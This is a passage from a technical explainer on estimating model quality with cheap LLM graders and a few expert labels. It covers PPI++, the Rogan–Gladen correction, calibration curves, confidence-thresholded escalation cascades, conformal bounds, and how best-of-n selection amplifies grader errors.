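where $\rho$ is the correlation between strong and weak labels. The expression in brackets can't exceed 1, so by this formula the weighted version is never less precise than the strong labels alone. In practice the company has to estimate $\lambda^*$ from the audit sample, which adds some noise when the sample is small. Researchers usually call this version PPI++.

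For model A, $\rho^2$ is 0.48 and $\lambda^*$ is 0.70. The margin falls to 0.030, and the estimate from the sample above is 0.712 − 0.70 × 0.015, or about 0.70. The sample efficiency factor is 1.84, so the company's 500 strong labels give as precise an estimate as 920 would without the weak grader. With only 2,000 weak labels the factor would be 1.62, and with an unlimited number it would be 1.92.

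The correction also restores the order of models A and B, which the weak scores had reversed. With 500 strong labels for each model, the estimated gap is centred on the true gap of six points in B's favour, with a margin of 4.1 points. The strong labels alone would give a margin of 5.5 points.

### Working back from sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have long had a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction based on the test's sensitivity and specificity, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. If the true score is $b$, the expected weak score is

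$$\bar w=pb+(1-q)(1-b)=(p+q-1)\,b+(1-q).$$

Solving for $b$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

$$\hat b=\frac{\bar w+q-1}{p+q-1}.$$

For model A this is (0.755 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or 0.455/0.65, which is exactly 0.70. The denominator is Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any error in the numerator.

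The company only has estimates of $p$ and $q$, so its interval must include their uncertainty. If the audit sample contains $n_1$ good answers and $n_0$ bad ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\bar w(1-\bar w)}{N}+(1-b)^2\,\frac{q(1-q)}{n_0}+b^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n_1}\right].$$

With 350 good and 150 bad answers, the margin for model A is 0.044. This is wider than the 0.040 from the strong labels alone, so the company would do better to ignore the weak grader than to correct it this way.

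Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using strong labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and even then the true score has to be near the middle of the scale. They measured seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and none met these conditions, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet them, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the grader.

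To avoid overconfidence in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind $p$ and $q$, and about two of each to the weak labels. They tested the resulting intervals by simulating a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 weak labels and 200 strong ones. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true scores, the 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few true scores where false positives and false negatives happen to cancel.

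On real Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate for each of six models in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so a corrected win rate of 50% would have a margin of error of 9 to 13 points, too wide to separate most neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### Choosing what goes into the strong sample

Lee and colleagues suggest narrowing the interval by choosing how many good and bad answers carry strong labels. When the grader is fairly accurate, the best ratio is roughly

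$$\frac{n_0}{n_1}\approx\frac{1-\bar w}{\bar w}\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1-p}}.$$

They estimate the error rates from a small pilot, for example ten answers of each kind, then apply this rule. For model A, the rule gives about 221 bad answers and 279 good ones, which reduces the margin from 0.044 to 0.041.

Nobody knows whether an answer is bad until a specialist has marked it. With 30% of answers bad, finding 221 of them by random sampling would take nearly 740 strong labels. The company could find bad answers faster by looking among those the weak grader failed, but that would make the grader's specificity look too high. The rule is therefore most useful when specialists have already marked enough answers and only the weak grader still has to be run on them.

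Stored answers usually have a different mix of good and bad from the new ones, which gives the Rogan–Gladen correction an advantage over PPI. Suppose half of the stored answers are bad, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same as on model A. The judge bias on the stored answers is then +12.5 points instead of +5.5, so PPI would correct A's score to 0.63. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 0.70, because $p$ and $q$ don't depend on the mix. But the stored answers must be as easy to grade as the new ones, which often won't be true if they came from a weaker model. If the company knows the sampling rates, it can also reweight the answers and use PPI.

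### Reusing one model's error rates for another

The Rogan–Gladen correction can fail if $p$ and $q$ are measured once and reused for every new model, with no further strong labels. In the running example, model B has a true score of 0.76 and a weak score of 0.732. With A's error rates, B's corrected score is (0.732 + 0.70 − 1)/0.65, or about 0.66, which is further from the true score than the weak score was.

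Correcting B's score with A's error rates makes it nearly ten points too low, while the uncorrected score was less than three points too low. A grader with A's error rates would have given a model of B's quality 0.794, which is 6.2 points more than B received. The formula counts that gap as evidence of bad answers, and dividing by 0.65 enlarges it to 9.5 points. With B's own rates, 0.90 and 0.80, the corrected score would be exactly 0.76.

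*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests this kind of reuse. In one simulation, model B was truly five points better than model A, and the grader's $J$ on A was 0.3. As the grader's $J$ on B rose above 0.3, the comparison based on shared error rates became steadily more biased. When $J$ on B reached 0.6, that comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. PPI++ with separate strong labels for each model stayed fairly accurate throughout.

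Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large was the grader. The table gives Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Uncorrected weak scores | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
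| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++, separate strong labels | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |
| PPI++, twice as many strong labels | −0.007 (−0.050 to +0.034) | +0.142 (+0.090 to +0.195) |

In biology, Gemma was about five points better than Qwen, but the correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. The grader's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

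PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and both of its intervals in the table miss the true value. The strong labels may have been unrepresentative by chance, since an estimator that is unbiased over many random samples can still miss on a particular one. Using Gemma 4 31B as the grader produced similar estimates, which would fit this explanation.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each graded model and the difference between the two values, $\Delta J$. He recommends treating a difference clearly away from zero as a reason not to share error rates. A small $\Delta J$ doesn't show that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, but the shared correction produced a confident difference between two models that were practically equal.

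Models A and B are one example of this. The grader's $J$ is 0.65 on A and 0.70 on B, and with 500 strong labels for each model that difference is smaller than its standard error. But sensitivity is five points lower on B and specificity is ten points higher. The two changes largely offset each other in $J$, but both lower B's weak score. The company should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately before sharing them across models. This requires strong labels for every model, which removes much of the saving.

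PPI does not avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that when the strong labels come from a different model, the PPI estimate is unbiased only if the weight $\lambda$ is $1/J$. The estimate is then the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimate, so it is just as sensitive to a low $J$.

### Which correction is most precise

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the variance of these methods with the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator could achieve in large samples. It shows that the best approach is to replace each weak label with the expected strong label for an answer that received that weak label.

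The company can do this by hand. Of the 385 audited answers that the weak grader passed, 340 were good, or 88.3%. Of the 115 that it failed, 16 were good, or 13.9%. Across all 10,000 answers, the grader passes 75.5% and fails 24.5%, so the estimated share of good answers is 0.755 × 0.883 + 0.245 × 0.139, or about 0.70.

Plain PPI treats a pass as worth 1 and a fail as worth 0, even though some verdicts are wrong. The weight in PPI++ shrinks the gap between these two values. With only two possible verdicts, a single weight is enough to make the best adjustment, so PPI++ with the optimal weight reaches the minimum variance. Chen and colleagues also prove that plain PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, and they found the same in simulations over a wide range of settings.

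Maximum likelihood, which chooses the values of $b$, $p$ and $q$ that best fit all the labels at once, also attains the minimum. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise because it uses the strong labels only to find $p$ and $q$, and leaves out the share of audited answers that the specialists passed.

The next table applies the variance formulas to model A and to a stronger model, C, whose true score is 0.90. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on C's answers. Each model has 500 strong labels and 10,000 weak ones.

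| Method | 95% margin for A | 95% margin for C |
|---|---|---|
| Strong labels alone | 0.040 | 0.026 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Plain PPI | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| PPI++ or maximum likelihood | 0.030 | 0.023 |

For C, plain PPI is worse than using the strong labels alone. The weak grader makes mistakes on 12% of C's answers, while C gets only 10% wrong, so giving the weak labels full weight adds more noise than it removes. Even at the best weight, 0.38, the weak grader makes little difference.

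### Why the saving is rarely more than twofold

The small gain for C reflects a general limit, which Dorner and colleagues prove. With unlimited weak labels, the variance of PPI++ is $(1-\rho^2)$ times the variance of the strong average, so the sample efficiency factor is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \rho^2=\frac{b(1-b)\,J^2}{\bar w(1-\bar w)}.$$

Dorner and colleagues first show that no other unbiased method can have a lower variance than PPI++. The values of $b$, $p$ and $q$ determine how often each combination of strong and weak verdicts occurs. From these probabilities, the Cramér–Rao bound gives the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate of $b$ can have. They calculate this bound for $n$ pairs of labels and $N$ weak labels, and it equals the variance of PPI++.

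The remaining step is to show that $\rho^2$ is small when the grader is no more accurate than the graded model. Let $a$ be the agreement rate, and suppose that it is at least one half and no higher than the model's true score $b$. The argument then runs as follows:

1. With $a$ and $b$ fixed, the only thing that can vary is how the grader's mistakes divide into wrong passes and wrong fails.
2. Calculus shows that $\rho^2$ is largest at one of the extremes, where the grader passes either all of the bad answers or none of them.
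3. If it passes all of them, $\rho^2$ is at most 1/9.
4. If it passes none of them, then
$$\rho^2=\frac{(a+b-1)(1-b)}{b\,(2-a-b)}.$$
This increases with $a$, and $a$ can't exceed $b$. Setting $a=b$ gives a maximum of $1-1/(2b)$.
5. That maximum is below one half whenever $b$ is below 1, so the sample efficiency factor stays below two.

Model C meets the condition, since the grader's agreement rate is 88% and C's true score is 0.90. Its weak score is 0.84, so $\rho^2$ is 0.09 × 0.36/(0.84 × 0.16), or 0.24, and the factor is about 1.3. Even with unlimited weak labels, 500 strong labels would give only as much precision as about 660 strong labels alone.

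If the grader shares all of the model's mistakes, as in the complete reversal of rankings described earlier, the saving is much smaller, a factor of at most 1.125. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving. A grader that passed a random 90% of C's answers without reading them would have an agreement rate of 82% and no judge bias, but its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the strong labels and so wouldn't reduce the number of strong labels needed.

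### The limit on real benchmarks

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving in strong labels on several benchmarks. On MMLU, the factor was below two, often well below, except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama-2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 graded Llama-3 70B, a weaker model.

On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's verdicts with the experts' majority verdicts, excluding ties. Across six models, the factor came close to two in some cases but never reached it. They also cite earlier studies of prediction-powered inference (PPI) in which the gain rarely exceeded 50%. Chaganty and colleagues had gained only about 10% with the 2018 formulas.

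Newer graders may do better on these benchmarks, but they will also have to grade newer models. The proof depends on the grader's accuracy relative to the graded model's, so general progress in AI doesn't remove the limit.

The saving can exceed a factor of two if the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades. If it makes half as many, the upper limit is four. A grader can have this advantage when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised grader. Reference solutions might also give a weak grader this advantage. Ordinary products often use cheaper models, and a leading model may grade those accurately enough for a large saving.

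Numerical scores work slightly better than yes-or-no verdicts because they include the grader's uncertainty. Dorner and colleagues replaced the verdicts with the probability that Llama 3.1-405B assigned to each model's answer on MMLU, which increased the saving for every model they tested. The saving factor stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 but slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the grader. Dorner and colleagues prove that the twofold limit on PPI++ also applies to numerical scores, under a corresponding condition on the grader's accuracy.

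A team can also divide the questions by subject and correct each group separately, since a grader that is weaker overall may be the stronger one in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tried this on the 57 subjects in MMLU. When GPT-4 graded the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1-405B, the factor stayed below two in every subject. It exceeded two in six subjects when Claude graded GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama 3.1-405B graded GPT-4.

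### Learning a curve from cheap scores to costly ones

Many graders give a score instead of a pass or fail. A 7 out of 10 from the weak grader may correspond to a 5 from the stronger evaluator, and the gap may differ at 9. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) therefore uses the strong labels to learn a curve that converts weak scores into expected strong scores.

They tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano was the weak grader, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the cost, was the reference evaluator. Five systems answered every prompt:

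- Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt, which served as the base
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a system set up to give poor and confusing answers, called "unhelpful"

GPT-5 scored all roughly 25,000 answers, so the researchers could check each method against the full set of strong labels. They compared 13 methods using between 500 and about 5,000 prompts, with strong labels on 5% to 100% of them, and repeated each combination 50 times.

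The recommended method has three steps. First, it fits a curve to the audited answers, constrained so that a higher input never gives a lower output. In the better-performing version, the input combines the weak score with the length of the answer. Second, it uses the curve to convert all the weak scores and averages the results. Third, it adds the average difference between the strong scores and the converted scores on the audited answers, as PPI does. It computes each difference with a curve fitted without that answer, to avoid overstating the curve's accuracy.

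Averaged over all settings, this method ordered 94.4% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 90.9% for the raw weak scores. Without answer length, it reached 91.8%, so most of the improvement came from accounting for length. These percentages come from only ten pairs. Four include the deliberately bad system, which should be easy to rank, and one compares the base model with a copy of itself, so there is almost no difference to detect.

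The scores themselves improved much more, with their typical error falling by 72%, from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Intervals around the raw weak scores never contained the true value. Intervals around the converted scores contained it only 15% to 52% of the time when the researchers treated the curve as exactly known. This rose to about 95% when they drew new samples of prompts 2,000 times, refitting the curve each time and including the final correction step. With few strong labels, most of the uncertainty comes from the curve, so intervals that leave out that uncertainty are far too narrow.

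### The cost saving and the transfer test

Landesberg and Narayan report 99% ranking accuracy with strong labels on 5% of the prompts, at one fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything. This is compatible with the twofold limit from Dorner and colleagues, which is based on how many strong labels would give the same precision. The 14-fold saving is relative to strong labels on every prompt, which would give narrower intervals.

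Much of the saving also comes from reusing one curve for all five systems. If a weak score costs 1 unit and a strong score costs 16, scoring all five systems with GPT-5 costs 80 units per prompt. Weak scores for all five, plus strong scores for 5% of the base model's answers, cost 5.8 units per prompt, which gives the reported saving of about 14-fold. Checking the other four systems with 200 strong labels each would reduce the saving to about 9.5-fold.

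The curve may not suit another system, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend a transfer test with 50 to 200 strong labels for each new one. The test checks whether the average difference between the strong scores and the converted scores is zero. The copy, the larger model and the model with a different prompt all passed.

The unhelpful system failed the transfer test. Its converted scores were 0.31 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked last, so the researchers kept it in the ranking results but did not report an absolute score for it. They also left it out of the accuracy and coverage figures, which therefore describe only the systems that passed. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini failed the transfer test when it graded its own code, with a smaller but still significant error of 0.065.

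A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one because the test can miss small errors. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, 200 strong labels give a standard error of 0.014, so the test would often miss an error of 0.02. An error of that size could be enough to reverse the ranking of two close competitors. A company that has 200 strong labels for each system can instead add each system's own average difference to its score. This is again PPI, which doesn't assume that the curve transfers.

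The researchers also tried reweighting the base model's existing answers to resemble another system's output, so that they would not have to generate new ones. This method ordered only 38% to 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The base model had rarely written answers typical of the other systems, so there was little relevant data to reweight.

Another limitation is that the experiment's reference evaluator, GPT-5, comes from the same company as the weak grader, so the two may share biases that human experts would not have. GPT-5 also scored each answer only once, with some randomness in its scores.

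Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 preference pairs, using the same number of strong labels for each. Both methods' intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were nine times as wide. The correction had to turn each numerical score into a yes or no, and $J$ was only about 0.41. Because the correction is also less precise than their method when the verdicts are yes-or-no to begin with, this comparison probably overstates what numerical scores alone add.

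The result reversed when the researchers changed how often the first option won in the sample with strong labels. It won 51% of the pairs being evaluated. When it won 30% or 70% of the pairs with strong labels, the learned curve was off by about 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate was off by at most one point. This confirms the advantage Lee and colleagues claim for the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

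### Choosing a method

PPI++ is the best default for yes-or-no verdicts when each model has a random audit sample. It doesn't assume that the grader behaves the same way on different models, and no unbiased method is more precise in large samples. The company can get almost the same result from the share of good answers among the grader's passes and the share among its fails, which may be easier to explain to colleagues.

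The Rogan–Gladen correction makes sense when the strong labels come from a set with a different, unknown mix of good and bad answers, and there is evidence that sensitivity and specificity carry over. It shouldn't be used to extend one audit to every new model. If $J$ is low, the interval may be too wide to support any conclusion.

For numerical scores, a learned curve uses more of the information than a pass mark does. Answer length, or another feature that the audit has linked to errors, is worth including as an input. Each new system still needs some strong labels of its own.

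Even a small sample efficiency factor can justify using the weak grader. The 10,000 weak labels improve the estimate as much as about 420 additional strong labels would for model A, and about 150 for model C. If a specialist charges $10 per answer and a weak verdict costs one cent, the company spends $100 on weak labels to save $4,200 for model A or $1,500 for model C. If the reference evaluator is instead a stronger model that costs only 16 times as much as the weak grader, 10,000 weak labels cost as much as 625 strong ones, and the company would do better to buy more strong labels for both models.

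The company should choose a correction method before seeing the corrected scores, because otherwise it could pick the one that most favours its own model. Besides the audit figures, Fiedler recommends reporting the method, whether models share strong labels, and $J$ with its interval. If $J$ is close to zero for one of the models, the report should make a weaker claim about the comparison, even if one of the methods produces a narrow interval.

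## Bounding the remaining error and deciding what to escalate

The corrections above improve an average but don't change individual verdicts. A company that acts on individual verdicts, for example by publishing every answer that passes, also needs to know how often a verdict may be wrong and which cases to send to a better evaluator.

### The bound from an audit

Suppose the specialists check 300 random cases and agree with the weak grader on every one. The grader's true error rate (its rate of disagreement with them) may still be above zero. If it were $R$, the chance of 300 agreements would be $(1-R)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $R$ is 0.99%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When an audit of $n$ random cases finds no disagreements, this bound is approximately $3/n$.

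If the audit finds $k$ disagreements, the upper bound is

$$\sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\},$$

the largest error rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements in $n$ cases would still have a probability of at least $\delta$. The confidence level is $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, one disagreement in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. In the running example, the grader disagreed with the specialists on 61 of 500 cases, which gives a bound of 14.9%.

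Judge bias can't exceed the error rate, so a 1% bound on the grader's error rate for each of two models also limits its error on the gap between them to two percentage points.

All of this holds only for cases from the distribution the audit sampled. It also describes an average, which can hide a rare weakness. Suppose the grader always overrates one kind of answer, which makes up 0.5% of cases. An audit of 300 cases would include none of these answers about 22% of the time. The weakness does little harm while such answers are rare, but selecting for high-scoring outputs can make them common.

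### Keeping the confident verdicts

An error rate of up to 14.9% is too high for many uses. With selective grading, the company keeps the weaker grader's verdict only if the grader's confidence reaches a threshold, and escalates the other cases to a better evaluator. The share of cases kept is called coverage. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the threshold so that the error rate among the kept cases stays below a target.

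Suppose the company wants at most 5% error among the kept cases and accepts a 10% risk of setting the threshold too low. It sorts its 500 audited cases by the grader's confidence (the breakdown is invented for this example).

| Confidence at least | Cases kept | Wrong verdicts | Measured error | Upper bound at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 4.2% |
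| 0.85 | 320 | 11 | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.80 | 370 | 18 | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| No threshold | 500 | 61 | 12.2% | 14.3% |

The test starts at the strictest threshold and relaxes it one step at a time until the upper bound exceeds the target. Here that happens at 0.85, so the company uses 0.90. The strictest threshold must keep at least 45 audited cases, because with fewer the bound is above 5% even if there are no errors.

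Trying many thresholds usually increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck, but the fixed order prevents this. The company can end up with too high an error rate only if the test passes the strictest threshold whose true error rate is above the target, and the chance of this is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least 90% over the draw of the audit sample, the grader will agree with the specialists on at least 95% of the cases it keeps.

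The guarantee holds even if the measure of confidence is poor. If the grader is often confident and wrong, the test will set a strict threshold, which lowers coverage. In this example the grader keeps half of the cases, leaving about 5,000 of the 10,000 answers for specialists who only had time for 500. The company could accept a higher error rate or send the uncertain cases to a stronger model first.

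### A cascade of graders

Jung and colleagues use such a cascade with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo as graders. Each case goes to a more expensive grader only if the cheaper ones have low confidence. The test sets a separate threshold for each grader, using only the audit cases that the earlier graders escalated and allowing each grader a $\delta/3$ risk of exceeding the target error rate. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the three graders' error rates, so it can exceed the target only if at least one of theirs does. The chance of that is at most $3\times\delta/3$, or $\delta$.

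Coverage depends on how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. The probabilities that models assigned to their own verdicts were a poor guide to whether those verdicts were right. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4-turbo's probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by 22 points on average, and asking it to state its confidence in words and numbers was no better. Mistral-7B's probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones slightly worse than chance.

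Jung and colleagues therefore simulate several annotators. They prompt the model five times, each time with five example judgments from a different person, and average the probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. This reduced the average gap from 22 points to about 10 for GPT-4-turbo and from 37 to about 8 for Mistral-7B. However, giving GPT-4-turbo examples with random labels reduced its gap to 11 points, so on this dataset most of the improvement came from varying the prompt rather than imitating real people.

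The main experiments used 500 human-labelled cases to set the thresholds, with $\delta$ at 10%, and repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. The target for agreement with people was 90% on TL;DR, a set of paired summaries, and 85% on Chatbot Arena.

| Method | TL;DR coverage | TL;DR splits that met the target | Arena coverage | Arena splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
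| GPT-4 on every case | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold from measured error alone | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the threshold test | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold based on the measured error alone missed the target about half the time, because the true error is often just above the target when the measured error is just below it. The cascade met the target about as often as the theory predicts, and its coverage was similar to the threshold's. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts that the cascade kept.

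Whether the cascade saves money depends on how many annotators it simulates. With five, OpenAI's models cost 2.8 times as much on Chatbot Arena as querying GPT-4 once per case. With one, they cost about two-thirds as much as that GPT-4 baseline, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. When the target was 80%, a cascade without GPT-4 kept 68% of cases for about an eighth of the cost.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether the thresholds hold when the graded models change. They split the Chatbot Arena models into two groups, set the thresholds on one and tested them on the other. At a target of 85%, the cascade still succeeded in 91% of splits, though coverage fell to 55.4%. This is encouraging, but both groups came from the same period. A new model stronger than all of them would be a harder test, and the results on aging graders are a reason for caution. A company can check a new model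 with a small fresh sample, as in the transfer test from *Causal Judge Evaluation*.

The escalated cases also tend to be harder for people. On 600 Chatbot Arena cases with three to five human annotators each, an average of 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on the cases the cascade kept, compared with 81.5% on those it didn't. A single specialist's verdict on an escalated case is therefore less reliable than usual, and some of these cases may have no clear answer.

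### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction methods use a labelled sample to put a guaranteed limit on errors in new cases. They require the labelled and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as when both are drawn at random from the same pool. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies conformal prediction to graders that choose between two answers.

For a target error rate of $\alpha$, SCOPE scores each threshold by adding $\alpha$ for every correct verdict above it and subtracting $1-\alpha$ for every wrong one. It then uses the most lenient threshold with a total of at least 1, which is enough to allow for a mistake on the next case. In the table of thresholds above, with $\alpha$ at 5%, keeping 320 cases, 11 of them wrong, gives a total of 0.05 × 320 − 11, or 5. Keeping 370 gives only 0.5. SCOPE would therefore keep 320 audited cases, compared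 with 250 under the test from *Trust or Escalate*.

SCOPE can keep more verdicts because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the error rate on average over many possible audit samples, so the threshold from one company's sample may allow too many errors. Jung and colleagues limit the chance of this to $\delta$, so their method is safer for a company that will set its threshold once and rely on it for months.

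SCOPE also has a measure of confidence that takes less compute. It shows the grader each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities the grader gives to the same answer. If that answer gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, so the case counts as uncertain. This requires two calls per pair and access to the grader's probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

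Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, using half of the pairs to set the threshold. With a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every model and benchmark. Coverage, the share of cases kept, varied much more. On MT-Bench it was 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 54% for Llama-3.1-70B, and with a 5% target it fell to 1.8% and 7.2%. SCOPE often kept more cases than a simpler rule based on measured error, even though SCOPE's error budget is stricter. The gain must therefore come from its measure of confidence, since the simpler rule used the grader's probability with the responses shown in only one order.

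For numerical scores, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put an interval around each rating. In its simplest form, the method measures the gap between the weak and strong scores on each audited case. With 500 cases and 90% coverage, it takes the 451st smallest gap. If that gap is two points, a weak score of 7 becomes an interval from 5 to 9, and such intervals will contain the strong score at least 90% of the time. The company could escalate an answer if its interval includes the pass mark. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to several graders, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an uncertain grader of factual claims look up evidence before it abstains.

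Both kinds of guarantee hold only on average over all cases. A 90% interval might contain the strong score for 95% of short answers but only 70% of long ones. If the audit has found a feature linked to errors, the company should check coverage separately for cases that have it.

### Comparing models when the grader abstains

Selective grading can distort a comparison between models even if every kept verdict is correct. Suppose the grader keeps its verdicts on 80% of model A's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Model B's correct answers are oddly worded, so the grader keeps its verdicts on 60% of those and 50% of the wrong ones.

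| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Good answers kept | 5,600 | 4,560 |
| Bad answers kept | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Coverage | 68.0% | 57.6% |
| Score on kept answers | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Model B is six points better than model A, but A leads by three points on the answers the grader did not abstain from grading. This ranking is wrong because whether the grader abstains depends on both the model and the quality of the answer.

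Some evidence suggests that real graders behave like this. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) gave graders pairs of maths solutions in which exactly one was correct. The graders were more accurate when the correct solution came from the model that was better at the task overall. If they are also more confident in those cases, they will abstain more often when the weaker model is right, which would exaggerate the stronger model's lead. The human disagreement on escalated cases suggests a similar distortion, since dropping close contests leaves mostly clear wins.

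Different graders also abstain on different cases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) let graders of images and text answer "N/A" when they couldn't properly evaluate a response, and left those cases out of the scores. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL answered "N/A" in nearly half the cases in one group of tests, while LLaVA-Critic rarely did. When graders failed to abstain, their scores were as unreliable as before.

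The company can avoid the distortion by including the escalated cases in the final score. The reference evaluator would pass 1,400 of A's 3,200 escalated answers, so A's score would be (5,600 + 1,400)/10,000 = 0.70, which is its true score. If there are too many escalated answers to mark, a random sample is enough. With 250 strong labels on A's escalated answers, the 95% margin of sampling error on A's overall score is about two points.

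At an error rate of 5%, errors among the kept answers could still shift A's score by up to 3.4 points and B's by up to 2.9, which together is slightly more than the true gap between the models. The threshold test doesn't rule this out, and if the audit pooled several models, its 5% limit applies only to their average error rate. For a close comparison, the company should also take a random sample of each model's kept answers and use PPI to correct each model's score.

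If nobody marks the escalated answers, the company can only give a range for each model's score. A's true score could be anywhere from 0.56, if every escalated answer is bad, to 0.88, if every one is good. For B the range is 0.46 to 0.88. These ranges overlap, so the kept answers alone can't establish which model is better.

### Why selection weakens the bound

An audit of ordinary outputs provides much weaker evidence about outputs selected for their high scores. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a model writes $n$ answers to a question and a grader picks the one with the highest score. If the grader overrates 2% of ordinary outputs, then up to 32% of its picks can be overrated when it chooses the best of 16.

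This limit follows from a simple fact: best-of-$n$ can multiply the probability of any output by at most $n$. An output can win only if it appears among the $n$ draws. If its ordinary probability is $\pi(y)$, the chance that it appears is at most $n\pi(y)$. The same result follows from a formula in Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If no two outputs have the same score, the probability that $y$ wins is

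$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

Here $F(y)$ is the chance that a random output scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference between them is $\pi(y)$. Factoring gives

$$F^n-(F^-)^n=(F-F^-)\left[F^{n-1}+F^{n-2}F^-+\dots+(F^-)^{n-1}\right].$$

The bracket has $n$ terms, none larger than 1, so $\pi^{(n)}(y)\le n\,\pi(y)$. Adding this up over all outputs that fool the grader gives a bound of 16 × 2%, or 32%, for the group.

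The exact worst case is slightly lower. If the outputs that fool the grader always get the highest scores, one of them is selected whenever at least one appears, which has probability 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. If the grader's mistakes were unrelated to its scores, the rate would stay at 2%. But a grader that wrongly passes bad answers has by definition scored them too high, so selection will usually increase the rate.

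The 1% error bound from a clean audit of 300 ordinary outputs therefore rises to 16% for the best of 16. Keeping the bound for selected outputs at 2% would require an error rate below 0.125% on ordinary ones, which takes about 2,400 strong labels with no disagreements to establish. Auditing the winners directly takes far fewer labels. If 300 random winners contain no errors, their error rate is below about 1%, whatever the rate among the other candidates.

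Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a corresponding result for numerical scores. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared difference between the weak score and the true quality of ordinary outputs, the average error on the selected output is at most about

$$\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

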